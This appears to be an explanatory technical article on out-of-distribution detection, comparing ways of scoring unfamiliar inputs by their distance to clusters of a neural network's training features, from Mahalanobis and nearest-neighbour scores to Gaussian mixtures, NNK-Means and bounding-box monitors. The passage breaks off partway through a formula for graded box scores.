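# Scoring unfamiliar inputs by their distance to clusters of training features: number of clusters, linkage rule and monitored layers

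## What problem does a feature-distance detector solve?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of noticing when a trained machine-learning model receives an input unlike the data it learned from. Inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data are called in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD), or unfamiliar. A feature-distance detector uses the intermediate numbers, or features, that a neural network computes from an input. It measures how far a new input's features lie from those of the training inputs and treats a large distance as evidence that the input is unfamiliar.

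Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. An ordinary classifier cannot report that a picture belongs to none of its classes. Its last step produces one number per class, called a logit, and a formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. These probabilities add up to 100% for any input, so a network trained on cats and dogs will divide the full 100% between cat and dog even when it is given a photograph of an aeroplane. The design assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, which nobody can guarantee outside the laboratory. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-set assumption.

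### Why confidence is a poor warning

A network's confidence is the largest of its class probabilities, and it can be high even when an input fits no class. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. They attribute this to the exponential in softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. With two classes, a gap of 3 between the logits gives 95% confidence.

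*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, under a mild condition on the weights, the confidence of a classifier built from ReLU units approaches 100% as an input is multiplied by larger and larger factors. ReLU units replace negative numbers by zero, so the network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The scaled input eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from then on the gap between the top logit and the rest grows with the factor. The theorem assumes unbounded inputs, but pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. The researchers therefore scaled up noise images until confidence reached 99.9%, then clipped the pixels to the valid range. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained on small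 photographs of animals and vehicles, still gave 99.9% of the clipped images a confidence above 95%.

Ordinary photographs produce a milder version of the problem. That CIFAR-10 network averaged 94.9% confidence on its own test images and 80.0% on pictures of house numbers. Hendrycks and Gimpel showed that confidence can serve as a baseline detector, but 80% is still high for a network that can only label house numbers as animals or vehicles. Confidence depends on how far an input lies from the boundaries between classes, and an input can be far from every boundary while also being far from all the training data. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, a 2026 paper on prediction sets, gives the example of a diagnostic classifier that receives a non-medical image and returns "tuberculosis" as its one confident answer.

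### Features, layers and post-hoc detectors

A neural network computes its answer in layers, each of which transforms the previous layer's output. The list of numbers that a chosen layer produces for an input is that input's feature vector, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The network computes its class scores from the output of the penultimate layer. In ResNet-18, a common image network, that output has 512 numbers.

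Early layers respond to edges, colours and fine texture, while deep layers respond to larger structures that are relevant to the class (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*). Training encourages the network to separate the classes by the penultimate layer, so training images of one class tend to cluster together there. Feature-distance detectors assume that familiar inputs will land in these crowded parts of the feature space and unfamiliar inputs in emptier ones.

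A feature-distance detector is usually post-hoc, meaning that it works on a finished network without retraining. The alternative is to change the training. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) fine-tuned classifiers to spread their probability evenly over the classes when given images from a large, unrelated set. This improved detection a good deal, but it required further training and a supply of outliers. A post-hoc detector needs only the finished network and its training data, and it leaves the network's predictions unchanged.

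A feature-distance detector can miss unfamiliar inputs whose features lie close to the training features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that being far from the training features is not the same as coming from another distribution. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it with dogs. Nothing in the training had required the network to tell dogs from cats, and the dog features fell among the cat features, so a distance-based detector did barely better than guessing. No way of grouping the penultimate-layer features can separate two sets of points that coincide, although the features in an earlier layer may still differ.

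Li and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on labelled ID and OOD features from networks trained on ImageNet, a far larger photograph collection. It still could not cleanly separate the harder OOD sets. They call the remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method. That slightly overstates the result, since a nonlinear classifier might do better, but the dog experiment does not depend on this claim.

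### Scores, thresholds and two ways to grade them

A detector assigns each input $x$ an OOD score $S(x)$, with higher scores for more unfamiliar inputs. It flags the input if $S(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$ and accepts it otherwise. In some papers, lower scores mean more unfamiliar inputs, and multiplying those scores by $-1$ converts them to this convention. Setting the threshold requires no unfamiliar inputs, since it is usually chosen to accept 95% of a batch of ID inputs.

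Researchers grade detectors with two measures, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose twenty ID inputs receive the whole numbers from 1 to 20 as scores, and four OOD inputs receive 6.5, 18.5, 24 and 30.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. The 4 OOD and 20 ID inputs here form 80 pairs. The OOD input at 6.5 scores higher than 6 of the ID inputs, the one at 18.5 scores higher than 18, and the other two score higher than all 20. That makes 64 of the 80 pairs, so the AUROC is 80%. Random guessing would get 50% and a perfect detector 100%. Softmax confidence reached 90% when Hendrycks and Gimpel used it to tell noise from digits, and the dog detector reached 53.7%.

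FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts at a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. In the toy case, a threshold of 19 accepts nineteen of the twenty ID inputs. It also accepts the OOD inputs at 6.5 and 18.5, so FPR95 is 50%.

FPR95 stands for "false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate", and papers differ on which inputs count as positive. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, count ID inputs as positive, which gives the definition above. Hendrycks and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive in the Outlier Exposure paper, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs. To catch all four OOD inputs in the toy case, the threshold has to drop below 6.5, which also flags fourteen of the twenty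 ID inputs, so the same scores give an FPR95 of 70%. AUROC is 80% under either convention, which makes it easier to compare between papers.

Neither measure depends on how rare unfamiliar inputs are. If one input in a hundred is OOD, a detector whose threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs will raise about five false alarms for every OOD input, even if it catches every OOD input.

### The test sets

To test a detector, researchers train a network on one collection of images and draw the unfamiliar inputs from others. Two small collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, are the most widely used, and both contain 32-by-32-pixel colour images. CIFAR-10 appears in 87% of the publications that *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) examined. It has 10 classes with 5,000 training images each, while CIFAR-100 has 100 classes with 500 each. This difference matters for clustering,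 because splitting a CIFAR-100 class into ten groups leaves about fifty images in each. ImageNet-1K is much larger, with 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers use a 200-class subset, ImageNet-200, for experiments that need less computation.

Papers used to test detectors on different pairings of training data and unfamiliar collections. The benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) began to standardise these pairings, and *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended it to full-scale ImageNet. The benchmark sorts the unfamiliar collections into near-OOD sets, which closely resemble the training data, and far-OOD sets, which hardly resemble it.

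| Training data | Training images per class | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-1K | about 1,200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

For the CIFAR networks, the near sets contain other everyday objects. CIFAR-100 has a pickup truck class, for instance, while CIFAR-10 has trucks and automobiles. The far sets hold digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), surface patterns (Textures) and scenery (Places365). Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet, and 1,305 from Places365 because those images overlapped with CIFAR.

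ImageNet's thousand classes are so varied that "similar" is hard to define, so Zhang and colleagues instead sorted the test collections by how well existing detectors did on them and put the hard ones in the near group. These were SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-picked images. The far group includes iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals, and OpenImage-O, a varied selection of web photographs. Near-OOD results on ImageNet are therefore low partly because the group was chosen to be hard, which is not so for CIFAR. Researchers still use both the CIFAR and ImageNet groups, for example in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026).

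### Two older detectors and the ground between them

Any feature-distance detector has to describe where the training features lie, and two well-known papers do this in opposite ways. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) summarizes the training features with one mean per class and a single covariance matrix shared by all classes, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The out-of-distribution (OOD) score is the Mahalanobis distance from an input's features to the closest class mean. This distance scales each direction by how much the data vary along it.

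Lee and colleagues justified their method by inferring that the features of each class in a softmax classifier might follow a bell-shaped distribution. If the features of every class do, and all the classes have the same covariance, then the class probabilities take exactly the softmax form. But softmax probabilities don't imply bell-shaped features, so the inference is a guess. Lee and colleagues did have some evidence for it, since assigning each test image to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as the network itself.

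Four years later, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the guess and found that the features within a class failed a standard check for bell-shaped data. Their detector makes no assumption about how the features are distributed. It keeps the feature vectors of the training images, rescales each to length one, and scores a new input by its distance to the k-th nearest of them, with k set to 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. On one CIFAR-10 network and five OOD sets, its average FPR95 was 29.2%, against 37.9% for the Mahalanobis detector. It let through 47.8% of the Places365 scenes, against 83.5% for Mahalanobis, but did worse on house numbers, letting through 28.0% against 9.2%.

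The two detectors also differ in what they must store. For CIFAR-10 and a penultimate layer of 512 numbers, ten means and a covariance matrix take up roughly 270,000 numbers, while 50,000 stored feature vectors take up 25.6 million. Sun and colleagues reply that modern search software finds neighbours in milliseconds even among billions of images. But Yahiaoui and colleagues point out that the stored vectors are never reduced to a summary of fixed size, and that whoever runs the detector has to maintain a search index as the data change.

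Clustering, which falls between these two approaches, divides a set of points into groups whose members lie close to one another, without defining the groups in advance. The best-known method, k-means, takes the number of groups, K, as given and begins with K provisional centres. It assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its assigned points, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. (This K is unrelated to the k that counts neighbours.) The result can depend on the starting centres, and the method returns K groups whether or not the data contain that many.

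*SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) trains a network without class labels, divides all the training features into clusters with k-means, and scores each new input by its Mahalanobis distance to the closest cluster. Other detectors use the labels and cluster the features within each class.

The older designs can be seen as the two extremes of clustering within classes. If each class has one cluster, its centre is the class mean that Lee and colleagues used. If there are as many clusters as training images, every feature vector is its own centre, so the distance to the closest centre is the distance to the single nearest neighbour.

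## How do cluster means and covariances become a score?

A cluster-based detector summarises the training features in each cluster and scores a new input by its distance to the nearest summary. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Run the training inputs through the network and record the feature vector $z$ that the monitored layer, meaning the layer the detector reads, produces for each.
2. Normalise the vectors, usually by dividing each one by its length.
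3. Partition them into $K$ clusters. The class labels can serve as a partition, and so can the output of k-means or of agglomerative clustering, which starts with every point alone and keeps merging the two closest clusters.
4. Compute each cluster's mean $\mu_k$ and, if the distance requires it, its covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$.
5. Normalise a new input in the same way and take its distance to the closest cluster as its OOD score.
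6. Choose a threshold using ID inputs that played no part in steps 3 and 4.

For a cluster $C_k$ with $n_k$ members, the mean and covariance are

$$\mu_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in C_k} z_i,\qquad \Sigma_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in C_k}(z_i-\mu_k)(z_i-\mu_k)^\top .$$

The variances of the individual features lie on the diagonal of $\Sigma_k$.

Step 6 requires held-out data because the means and covariances fit the training features better than they fit new inputs from the same distribution. A threshold taken from the training features would be too low and flag too many familiar inputs. For SSD, Sehwag and colleagues split the training data into one part for fitting and another for calibration. Each cluster can also have its own threshold.

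### Normalising the features

On some networks, step 2 nearly halves the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced the effect to the lengths of the feature vectors. In a bell-shaped cloud with about a thousand dimensions, almost all the points lie at nearly the same distance from the origin, so the vectors of one class should have similar lengths. In SwinV2-B, an accurate ImageNet network with 1,024 features, the lengths varied widely within and between classes. Short vectors got low OOD scores whether the input was familiar or not, so the detector accepted unfamiliar images that produced short vectors, as plain black or single-colour images often do.

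On the NINCO test set, the Mahalanobis detector accepted 58.2% of unfamiliar images with the raw SwinV2-B features and 31.3% after the features were scaled to length one. Across 44 ImageNet models and five OOD sets, this scaling lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. Only three models got worse, and two came from a family whose feature lengths were already unproblematic.

Dividing a vector by its length discards the length completely. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, tried an adjustable version, $z/\lVert z\rVert^{\beta}$, in which $\beta=0$ leaves the vector unchanged and $\beta=1$ gives it length one. The best $\beta$ varied between models and OOD sets, and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in length. They also found a way to pick $\beta$ from ID data alone, which gave an average FPR95 of 35.3%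 over twelve transformer networks, against 36.0% for length one and 37.2% for raw features. These gains are much smaller than the average gain in Müller and Hein's collection, so the benefit depends heavily on the network.

### Three distances

The simplest OOD score is the Euclidean distance to the closest mean:

$$S_{\text{Euc}}(z)=\min_k \lVert z-\mu_k\rVert .$$

The cosine score depends only on the angle between the input and a mean:

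$$S_{\text{cos}}(z)=\min_k\left(1-\frac{z^\top\mu_k}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert\mu_k\rVert}\right).$$

If the input and the means all have length one, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine score, so the two rank inputs identically. Otherwise their rankings can differ.

The Mahalanobis score also uses the covariance:

$$S_{\text{Mah}}(z)=\min_k\,(z-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma_k^{-1}(z-\mu_k).$$

This is a squared distance. Most papers leave out the square root, which would not change the ranking.

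Here each cluster has its own covariance matrix. The alternative is a single matrix for all of them, the average of the cluster covariances weighted by cluster size:

$$\Sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k\Sigma_k ,$$

where $N$ is the number of training inputs. Lee and colleagues used this shared matrix with one cluster per class, and it remains the standard form of the detector. *Task Agnostic and Post-hoc Unseen Distribution Detection* (2022) and *MahaVar* (2026) both start from it.

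### Why the low-variance directions matter

The case for Mahalanobis scaling rests on the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. These are perpendicular directions along which the features vary without being correlated, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$. If an input lies a distance $a_i$ from the mean along that direction, then

$$\text{squared Euclidean}=\sum_i a_i^2,\qquad \text{squared Mahalanobis}=\sum_i \frac{a_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

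Suppose the variance is 100 along one direction and 0.01 along another, and an input deviates by 10 along the first and by 0.5 along the second. The first deviation is one standard deviation, which is ordinary, and the second is five, which is extremely rare. The squared Euclidean distance is 100 + 0.25, so nearly all of it comes from the ordinary deviation. The squared Mahalanobis distance divides each squared deviation by its variance, which gives 1 + 25, so most of it comes from the rare one.

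This helps only if unfamiliar inputs stand out along the low-variance directions. Sehwag and colleagues tested this by computing an AUROC along each eigenvector, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar. The directions of highest variance, which dominate Euclidean distance, separated the two sets worst.

*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) suggests a reason the distance works. A classifier that used only the nine directions of highest variance was 94.1% accurate, compared with 20.5% for one that used the other 503. Yet unfamiliar inputs varied more than familiar ones along those 503 directions too. One reading is that training spreads familiar inputs out along the few directions that separate the classes and squeezes them together along the rest, but does not squeeze unfamiliar inputs in the same way.

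This pattern doesn't hold for every network. Janiak and colleagues recomputed the score with only the highest-variance directions and then with only the lowest. One vision transformer detected unfamiliar inputs best using mainly low-variance directions. Some other networks came close to their best result with a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of the directions.

### Two points, four summaries

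This example shows how much the score depends on the choice of summary. Cluster A is wide and flat, with mean (0, 0) and covariance diag(4, 0.25). Cluster B is narrow and tall, with mean (6, 0) and covariance diag(0.25, 4). Both have the same number of points. The two inputs to score are $x=(3,0)$, halfway between the means, and $y=(0,2)$, directly above the centre of A.

| Summary of the training data | Score of $x$ | Score of $y$ | More unfamiliar |
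|---|---|---|---|
| Two means, Euclidean distance | 3 | 2 | $x$ |
| Two means, separate covariances | 2.25 | 16 | $y$ |
| Two means, shared covariance | 4.24 | 1.88 | $x$ |
| One mean and one covariance for everything | 0 | 2.69 | $y$ |

The last three rows are squared distances, so only the order within a row matters. With separate covariances, $x$ is 1.5 standard deviations from A along A's long axis, which gives 9/4 = 2.25. The point $y$ is four standard deviations away along A's short axis, which gives 4/0.25 = 16. If the training data came from these two bell-shaped clusters, they would be about 970 times denser around $x$ than around $y$, so it is right to rank $y$ as less familiar than $x$.

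The shared covariance reverses this result. Averaging the covariances of a wide, flat cluster and a narrow, tall one gives a circular covariance, diag(2.125, 2.125). Dividing by the same number in every direction leaves the Euclidean ranking unchanged, so the detector gains nothing from the covariance matrix.

Treating all the training features as a single cluster gives a mean of (3, 0), which is where $x$ is. The gap between A and B adds 9 to the horizontal variance, so the covariance is diag(11.125, 2.125). The ranking is right, but only by luck. The point $x$ scores 0, the lowest possible score, even though it lies on the outskirts of A and six standard deviations from B. If both clusters were much tighter, there would be no training features near the midpoint, but it would still score 0.

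The table has no row for the cosine score because the mean of A is the origin, which has no direction. Shifting all the data by the same amount would give the mean a direction, but it would also change every cosine score. Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances would stay the same.

### One covariance or one for each cluster?

Real clusters differ in shape. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019), Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues trained a small network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and plotted its two outputs. The two clouds of points had clearly different covariances. In *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025), Linderman, Chen and Linderman compared the covariance matrices of all 1,000 ImageNet classes in pairs and found larger differences than sampling variation would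 produce.

Separate covariances require a lot of data, however. With 512 features, a covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries. A CIFAR-100 class has only 500 training images, and 500 points can vary around their mean in at most 499 directions. The estimated variance is zero in at least 13 directions, so the matrix has no inverse. Splitting each CIFAR-10 class into ten equal clusters causes the same problem, since each cluster also has 500 images. A shared covariance avoids this by pooling all 50,000 images.

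Separate covariances also make the distances harder to compare. A very broad cluster has a small Mahalanobis distance to almost everything, so it can claim inputs that fit a tighter cluster better. Ahuja and colleagues therefore score inputs by the full log-likelihood of a bell-shaped distribution. Multiplied by −2, it is

$$(z-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma_k^{-1}(z-\mu_k)+\log\det\Sigma_k+d\log 2\pi ,$$

where $d$ is the number of features. The middle term penalises broad clusters. Doubling a cluster's spread in all 512 directions divides every squared distance by four, but it also adds about 710 to the penalty. With a shared covariance the last two terms are the same for every cluster, so the distance alone is enough. In the two-cluster example both determinants happen to equal 1, and the penalty changes nothing. Some cluster-based detectors use separate covariances and leave the penalty out, SSD among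 them when it has more than one cluster.

Ahuja and colleagues compared the two choices on several networks. Separate covariances raised the AUROC from 90.0% to 93.1% at the last block of a ResNet, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data. The gains were usually larger in earlier layers. On a digit classifier tested with pictures of clothing, the AUROC at one inner layer rose from 75.3% to 93.5%.

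To make the estimates possible, they first averaged groups of features and then kept only enough high-variance directions to preserve 99.5% of the variance, which sometimes removed up to 90% of the dimensions. This is hard to reconcile with the eigenvector argument, because the discarded low-variance directions are the ones Mahalanobis scaling is supposed to exploit. Perhaps the smallest variances are so hard to estimate that a detector works better without those directions.

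Linderman and colleagues used a model that pulls each class's covariance towards a common one and learns from the training data how hard to pull. The model gives a single shared covariance when the pull is extremely strong and separate covariances when it is very weak. They also tried simpler versions that keep only each feature's variance and ignore how features vary together. One of these adds a scale factor for each class, because a class's variances tended to be all larger or all smaller than average.

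| Covariance model (AUROC, near-OOD / far-OOD) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared by all classes | 89.8 / 92.4 | 80.2 / 83.0 | 79.3 / 92.7 |
| Full matrix for each class, pulled together | 90.6 / 93.5 | 79.2 / 81.2 | 70.7 / 86.3 |
| Variances only, for each class | 89.1 / 90.9 | 79.2 / 82.9 | 80.6 / 90.9 |
| Variances only, with a class scale factor | 88.3 / 90.7 | 78.1 / 79.3 | 81.0 / 90.7 |

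Using a full covariance matrix for each class helped a little on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 images per class, but lowered performance by almost nine points on the near-OOD sets for ImageNet. Each ImageNet matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, which must be estimated from only about 1,200 images. Linderman and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. The simpler variance-only models did better than the shared covariance on near-OOD images.

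All the scores in this table measure how much better an input fits the known classes than it fits a broad background distribution covering all the training data. A simpler score of this kind, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to the overall mean from the distance to the closest class mean. On the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-100, this subtraction raised the AUROC of the ordinary shared-covariance detector from 58.9% to 80.2%, far more than any choice of covariance did. In the two-cluster example, it leaves $x$ at 4.24 and lowers $y$ to −0.81, so the ranking is still wrong.

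Scores that don't use a covariance sometimes work best. In *Is it all a cluster game?*, Sinhamahapatra, Koner and colleagues (2022) compared cosine scores with Mahalanobis scores that used a separate covariance for each cluster, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. When the clusters were the classes, cosine scores always performed better. The main network was a ResNet-50, whose penultimate layer has 2,048 features, so the covariances must have been very hard to estimate, especially for CIFAR-100. Across all combinations of training method, clustering and distance, they found "no clear winner".

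### Partitions from a Gaussian mixture

The partition in step 3 also assumes that clusters are round and similar in width. K-means assigns each point to the nearest centre, so the boundary between two clusters is always straight and runs halfway between their centres. In the two-cluster example, A is so wide that a boundary halfway between the true means would assign about 7% of its points to B.

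A Gaussian mixture model (GMM) describes the data as a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions, called components, each with its own mean and covariance:

$$p(z)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal N(z;\mu_k,\Sigma_k),$$

where the weights $\pi_k$ add up to 1. The usual fitting method alternates between two steps. It first computes the probability that each point came from each component, and then recomputes the weights, means and covariances, with every point counting towards a component in proportion to that probability. If all the components have the same circular covariance and it shrinks towards zero, the method turns into k-means.

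The components can be stretched and tilted, so the boundaries between them can curve. In the example, points on the horizontal line through both means belong to A up to 4.8, to B between 4.8 and 8, and to A again beyond 8. A point at (9, 0) is 4.5 standard deviations from A and 6 from B, so the mixture assigns it to A even though B's mean is much closer.

A detector can use a GMM only to partition the points, assigning each to its most probable component, and then score by Mahalanobis distance as before. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues did this, and their results were similar to those with k-means but slightly better.

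The detector can also use $-\log p(z)$ as the OOD score, which accounts for all the components. Ahuja and colleagues show the advantage using points scattered along the edge of an ellipse. A single bell-shaped distribution is densest at the centre, where there are no points, while ten components can follow the edge.

On real features, the results were mixed. At the last block of the CIFAR-10 ResNet, replacing the single distribution for each class with a mixture raised the AUROC on house numbers from 93.1% to 94.2%, but lowered it on LSUN, a collection of scenes, from 80.8% to 78.2%. A mixture also makes the shortage of data worse, since every component needs its own covariance. Müller and Hein report that attempts to use GMMs as post-hoc detectors at ImageNet scale had so far failed.

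### Soft clustering and the NNK-Means detector

Every score so far except $-\log p(z)$ compares an input with one cluster at a time, whereas soft clustering describes an input using several centres. *Out-of-Distribution Detection through Soft Clustering with Non-Negative Kernel Regression* (Gulati, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses soft clustering to detect unfamiliar text. Its detector, NNK-Means, works on the vectors that the language model Sentence-BERT produces for passages of text.

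The detector stores a set of centres, called atoms, and training alternates between two steps. The first step finds the $k$ atoms nearest to each training vector and chooses non-negative weights for them so that their weighted sum is as close as possible to the vector. The second step keeps the weights fixed and moves the atoms to reduce the total reconstruction error.

A new input $q$ gets its own weights $\theta$ in the same way, and its OOD score is

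$$S(q)=\tfrac12\,\theta^\top K_{SS}\,\theta-\theta^\top K_{Sq}.$$

Here $K_{SS}$ holds the similarities between the chosen atoms, and $K_{Sq}$ holds their similarities to the input, both computed with a kernel function such as the dot product. If every vector has the same similarity to itself, the score equals half the squared reconstruction error minus a constant, so inputs that the atoms reconstruct badly get high scores.

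Suppose the atoms are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the input is at (0.5, 0.5). The distance to the closest atom is 0.71, but adding half of each atom gives exactly the input, so the reconstruction error is zero. Soft clustering can therefore cover the space between centres without extra centres, whether or not that space contains training data. In the earlier two-cluster example, with the dot product as the kernel, half of B's mean reproduces the midpoint $x$ exactly. Using many atoms, and only the nearest few for each input, should limit this problem.

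Gulati and colleagues tested the detector on several collections of text. One of them, CLINC150, contains user requests in 150 categories along with requests that fit none of them.

| Detector on CLINC150 | AUROC | What it stores | Time to score the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 97.9% | 15,000 training vectors | 7.0 s |
| k-means | 97.9% | 2,000 centres | 0.7 s |
| NNK-Means | 98.2% | 2,000 atoms | 0.6 s |
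| Mahalanobis, shared covariance | 97.8% | 150 means and one covariance matrix | 0.6 s |

NNK-Means needs 87% less storage than the nearest-neighbour detector, but k-means reduces storage by the same amount, so the reduction comes from clustering in general. With 768 numbers per vector, the Mahalanobis detector stores even less, about 0.7 million numbers compared with 1.5 million for the NNK-Means atoms.

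The advantage in accuracy depends on the language model. Gulati and colleagues also used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts on twenty topics, and treated some of the topics as unfamiliar. When they fine-tuned Sentence-BERT on the familiar topics, ordinary k-means beat NNK-Means in two of three settings. Without fine-tuning, NNK-Means did better in all three, by two to five points. They chose the numbers of atoms and k-means centres by the AUROC on validation data that included unfamiliar topics. They didn't tune the nearest-neighbour detector this way, so small margins over it are weak evidence of an advantage.

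Two variants change how many atoms the detector keeps. One penalises atoms that few training vectors use and deletes any that become unused. With a quarter of the newsgroup topics as familiar data, fewer than 100 atoms remained, and the AUROC was at least as good as with 2,000. The other variant learns a separate set of atoms for each class. Scoring the CLINC150 test set took 86 seconds because the program processed the 150 sets of atoms one after another, and the AUROC was slightly lower than with a single set.

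Some of the detector's mistakes came from the way the collection defines its topics. An advertisement for used beekeeping equipment, posted in a familiar newsgroup for items for sale, had a reconstruction error of 0.44. An advertisement for amplifier boards used to record brain and heart signals, posted in an unfamiliar medical newsgroup, had an error of only 0.20.

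## How do boxes around clusters become a score?

A bounding box describes a cluster by the smallest and largest value of each feature among its members, rather than by a mean and covariance. A box over $d$ features takes $2d$ numbers to store, and checking whether an input lies inside it takes at most $2d$ comparisons. The check requires no matrix inversion, so a cluster can have fewer members than there are features.

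Program analysts have long used ranges of this kind to track the values a program variable can take. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) applied them to neural networks. Its detector, called a monitor, only accepts or rejects an input. Later work turned the boxes into graded scores.

### The original monitor

Henzinger and colleagues build their monitor in three steps:

1. Run the training inputs through the network and collect the features of those it classifies correctly.
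2. Divide each class's feature vectors into clusters with k-means, adding clusters until another one brings little improvement.
3. Record the bounding box of each cluster.

The network first predicts a class for a new input. The monitor accepts the prediction if at least one box of that class contains the input's features, and otherwise rejects it. For example, if the network classifies an unfamiliar shape as a 1, but the shape's features fall only in a box for 7s, the monitor rejects the prediction.

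A confidence threshold is a special case of this rule. Accepting only predictions with at least 90% confidence amounts to drawing a box on the output layer that limits the probability of the predicted class to between 0.9 and 1.

Boxes are crude shapes, and Henzinger and colleagues also tried balls and octagons on MNIST digits. Balls were too coarse for features with very different ranges because a ball has the same radius in every direction. An octagon limits each feature and the sum and difference of every pair, so it fits the data more tightly than a box, but its storage and checking time grow with $d^2$. Octagons on one layer took 121 seconds, while boxes on four layers took 2 seconds, caught more unfamiliar digits and raised fewer false alarms. Because the boxes covered three more layers, the test is stronger evidence about running time than about which shape is better.

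Engineers still use box monitors. For example, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) includes one in a camera-based aircraft landing system, along with a check on operating conditions and another on image properties such as brightness and saturation.

### What the guarantee covers

The monitor never rejects an input that was used to build it, because that input's features lie in the box around its own cluster. This is the first proposition in *Outside the Box*, and it holds for any boxes built this way, whether or not they are useful. One huge box per class satisfies it, and so does a separate box around every training point, even though those separate boxes would reject nearly every new input.

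The second proposition applies to new inputs, but it assumes that the boxes have converged, meaning that no further input from a known class would enlarge them. A monitor with converged boxes never rejects a correct prediction, but nobody can confirm convergence from a finite sample. Henzinger and colleagues imitated convergence by adding the known classes' test images to the data that defined the boxes. The false alarms disappeared, as follows from the first proposition, and in many cases the monitor caught almost as many unfamiliar inputs as before.

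A short calculation shows how far from converged a box can be. Take a cluster with $n$ members and a new input from the same distribution, and suppose that no two inputs share exactly the same feature value. For any one feature, each of the $n+1$ values is equally likely to be the smallest, and equally likely to be the largest. The new value therefore falls outside the recorded range with probability $2/(n+1)$. A value outside its range is called an exceedance, and the expected number of exceedances over $d$ features is

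$$\frac{2d}{n+1}.$$

With 512 features, a familiar input falls outside the box on an average of 0.2 features for a cluster of 5,000 images and about 20 for a cluster of 50. Correlations between features don't change these averages. A monitor with many features and small clusters would probably reject a large share of familiar inputs if it required every feature to fall inside the box.

### Enlarging the boxes

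Henzinger and colleagues distinguish two causes of false alarms. If a familiar input falls just outside a box, the box is too tight, and enlarging it will help. If the input falls far outside, the training data probably contained nothing like it, and more data is needed.

The monitor enlarges a box by stretching every interval around its midpoint by the same factor. On MNIST, with five digits as familiar data and five as unfamiliar, enlarging the boxes by about 9% was just enough to remove every false alarm, so enlarging them further could only let in more unfamiliar digits. For a collection of German traffic signs with fewer than 1,000 training images per class, Henzinger and colleagues used coarser clusters and enlarged the boxes by 10%.

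Enlarging a box slightly can greatly increase its volume when there are many features. The traffic-sign network had 84 units in its last hidden layer, and stretching a box by 10% in each of the 84 dimensions multiplies its volume by about 3,000. The monitor then misses more unfamiliar inputs only if some of them fall in the added space.

The amount of stretching an input needs can also serve as a graded score. If a box has midpoint $m$ and half-widths $r_i$, it must grow by a factor of

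$$\max_i \frac{|z_i-m_i|}{r_i}$$

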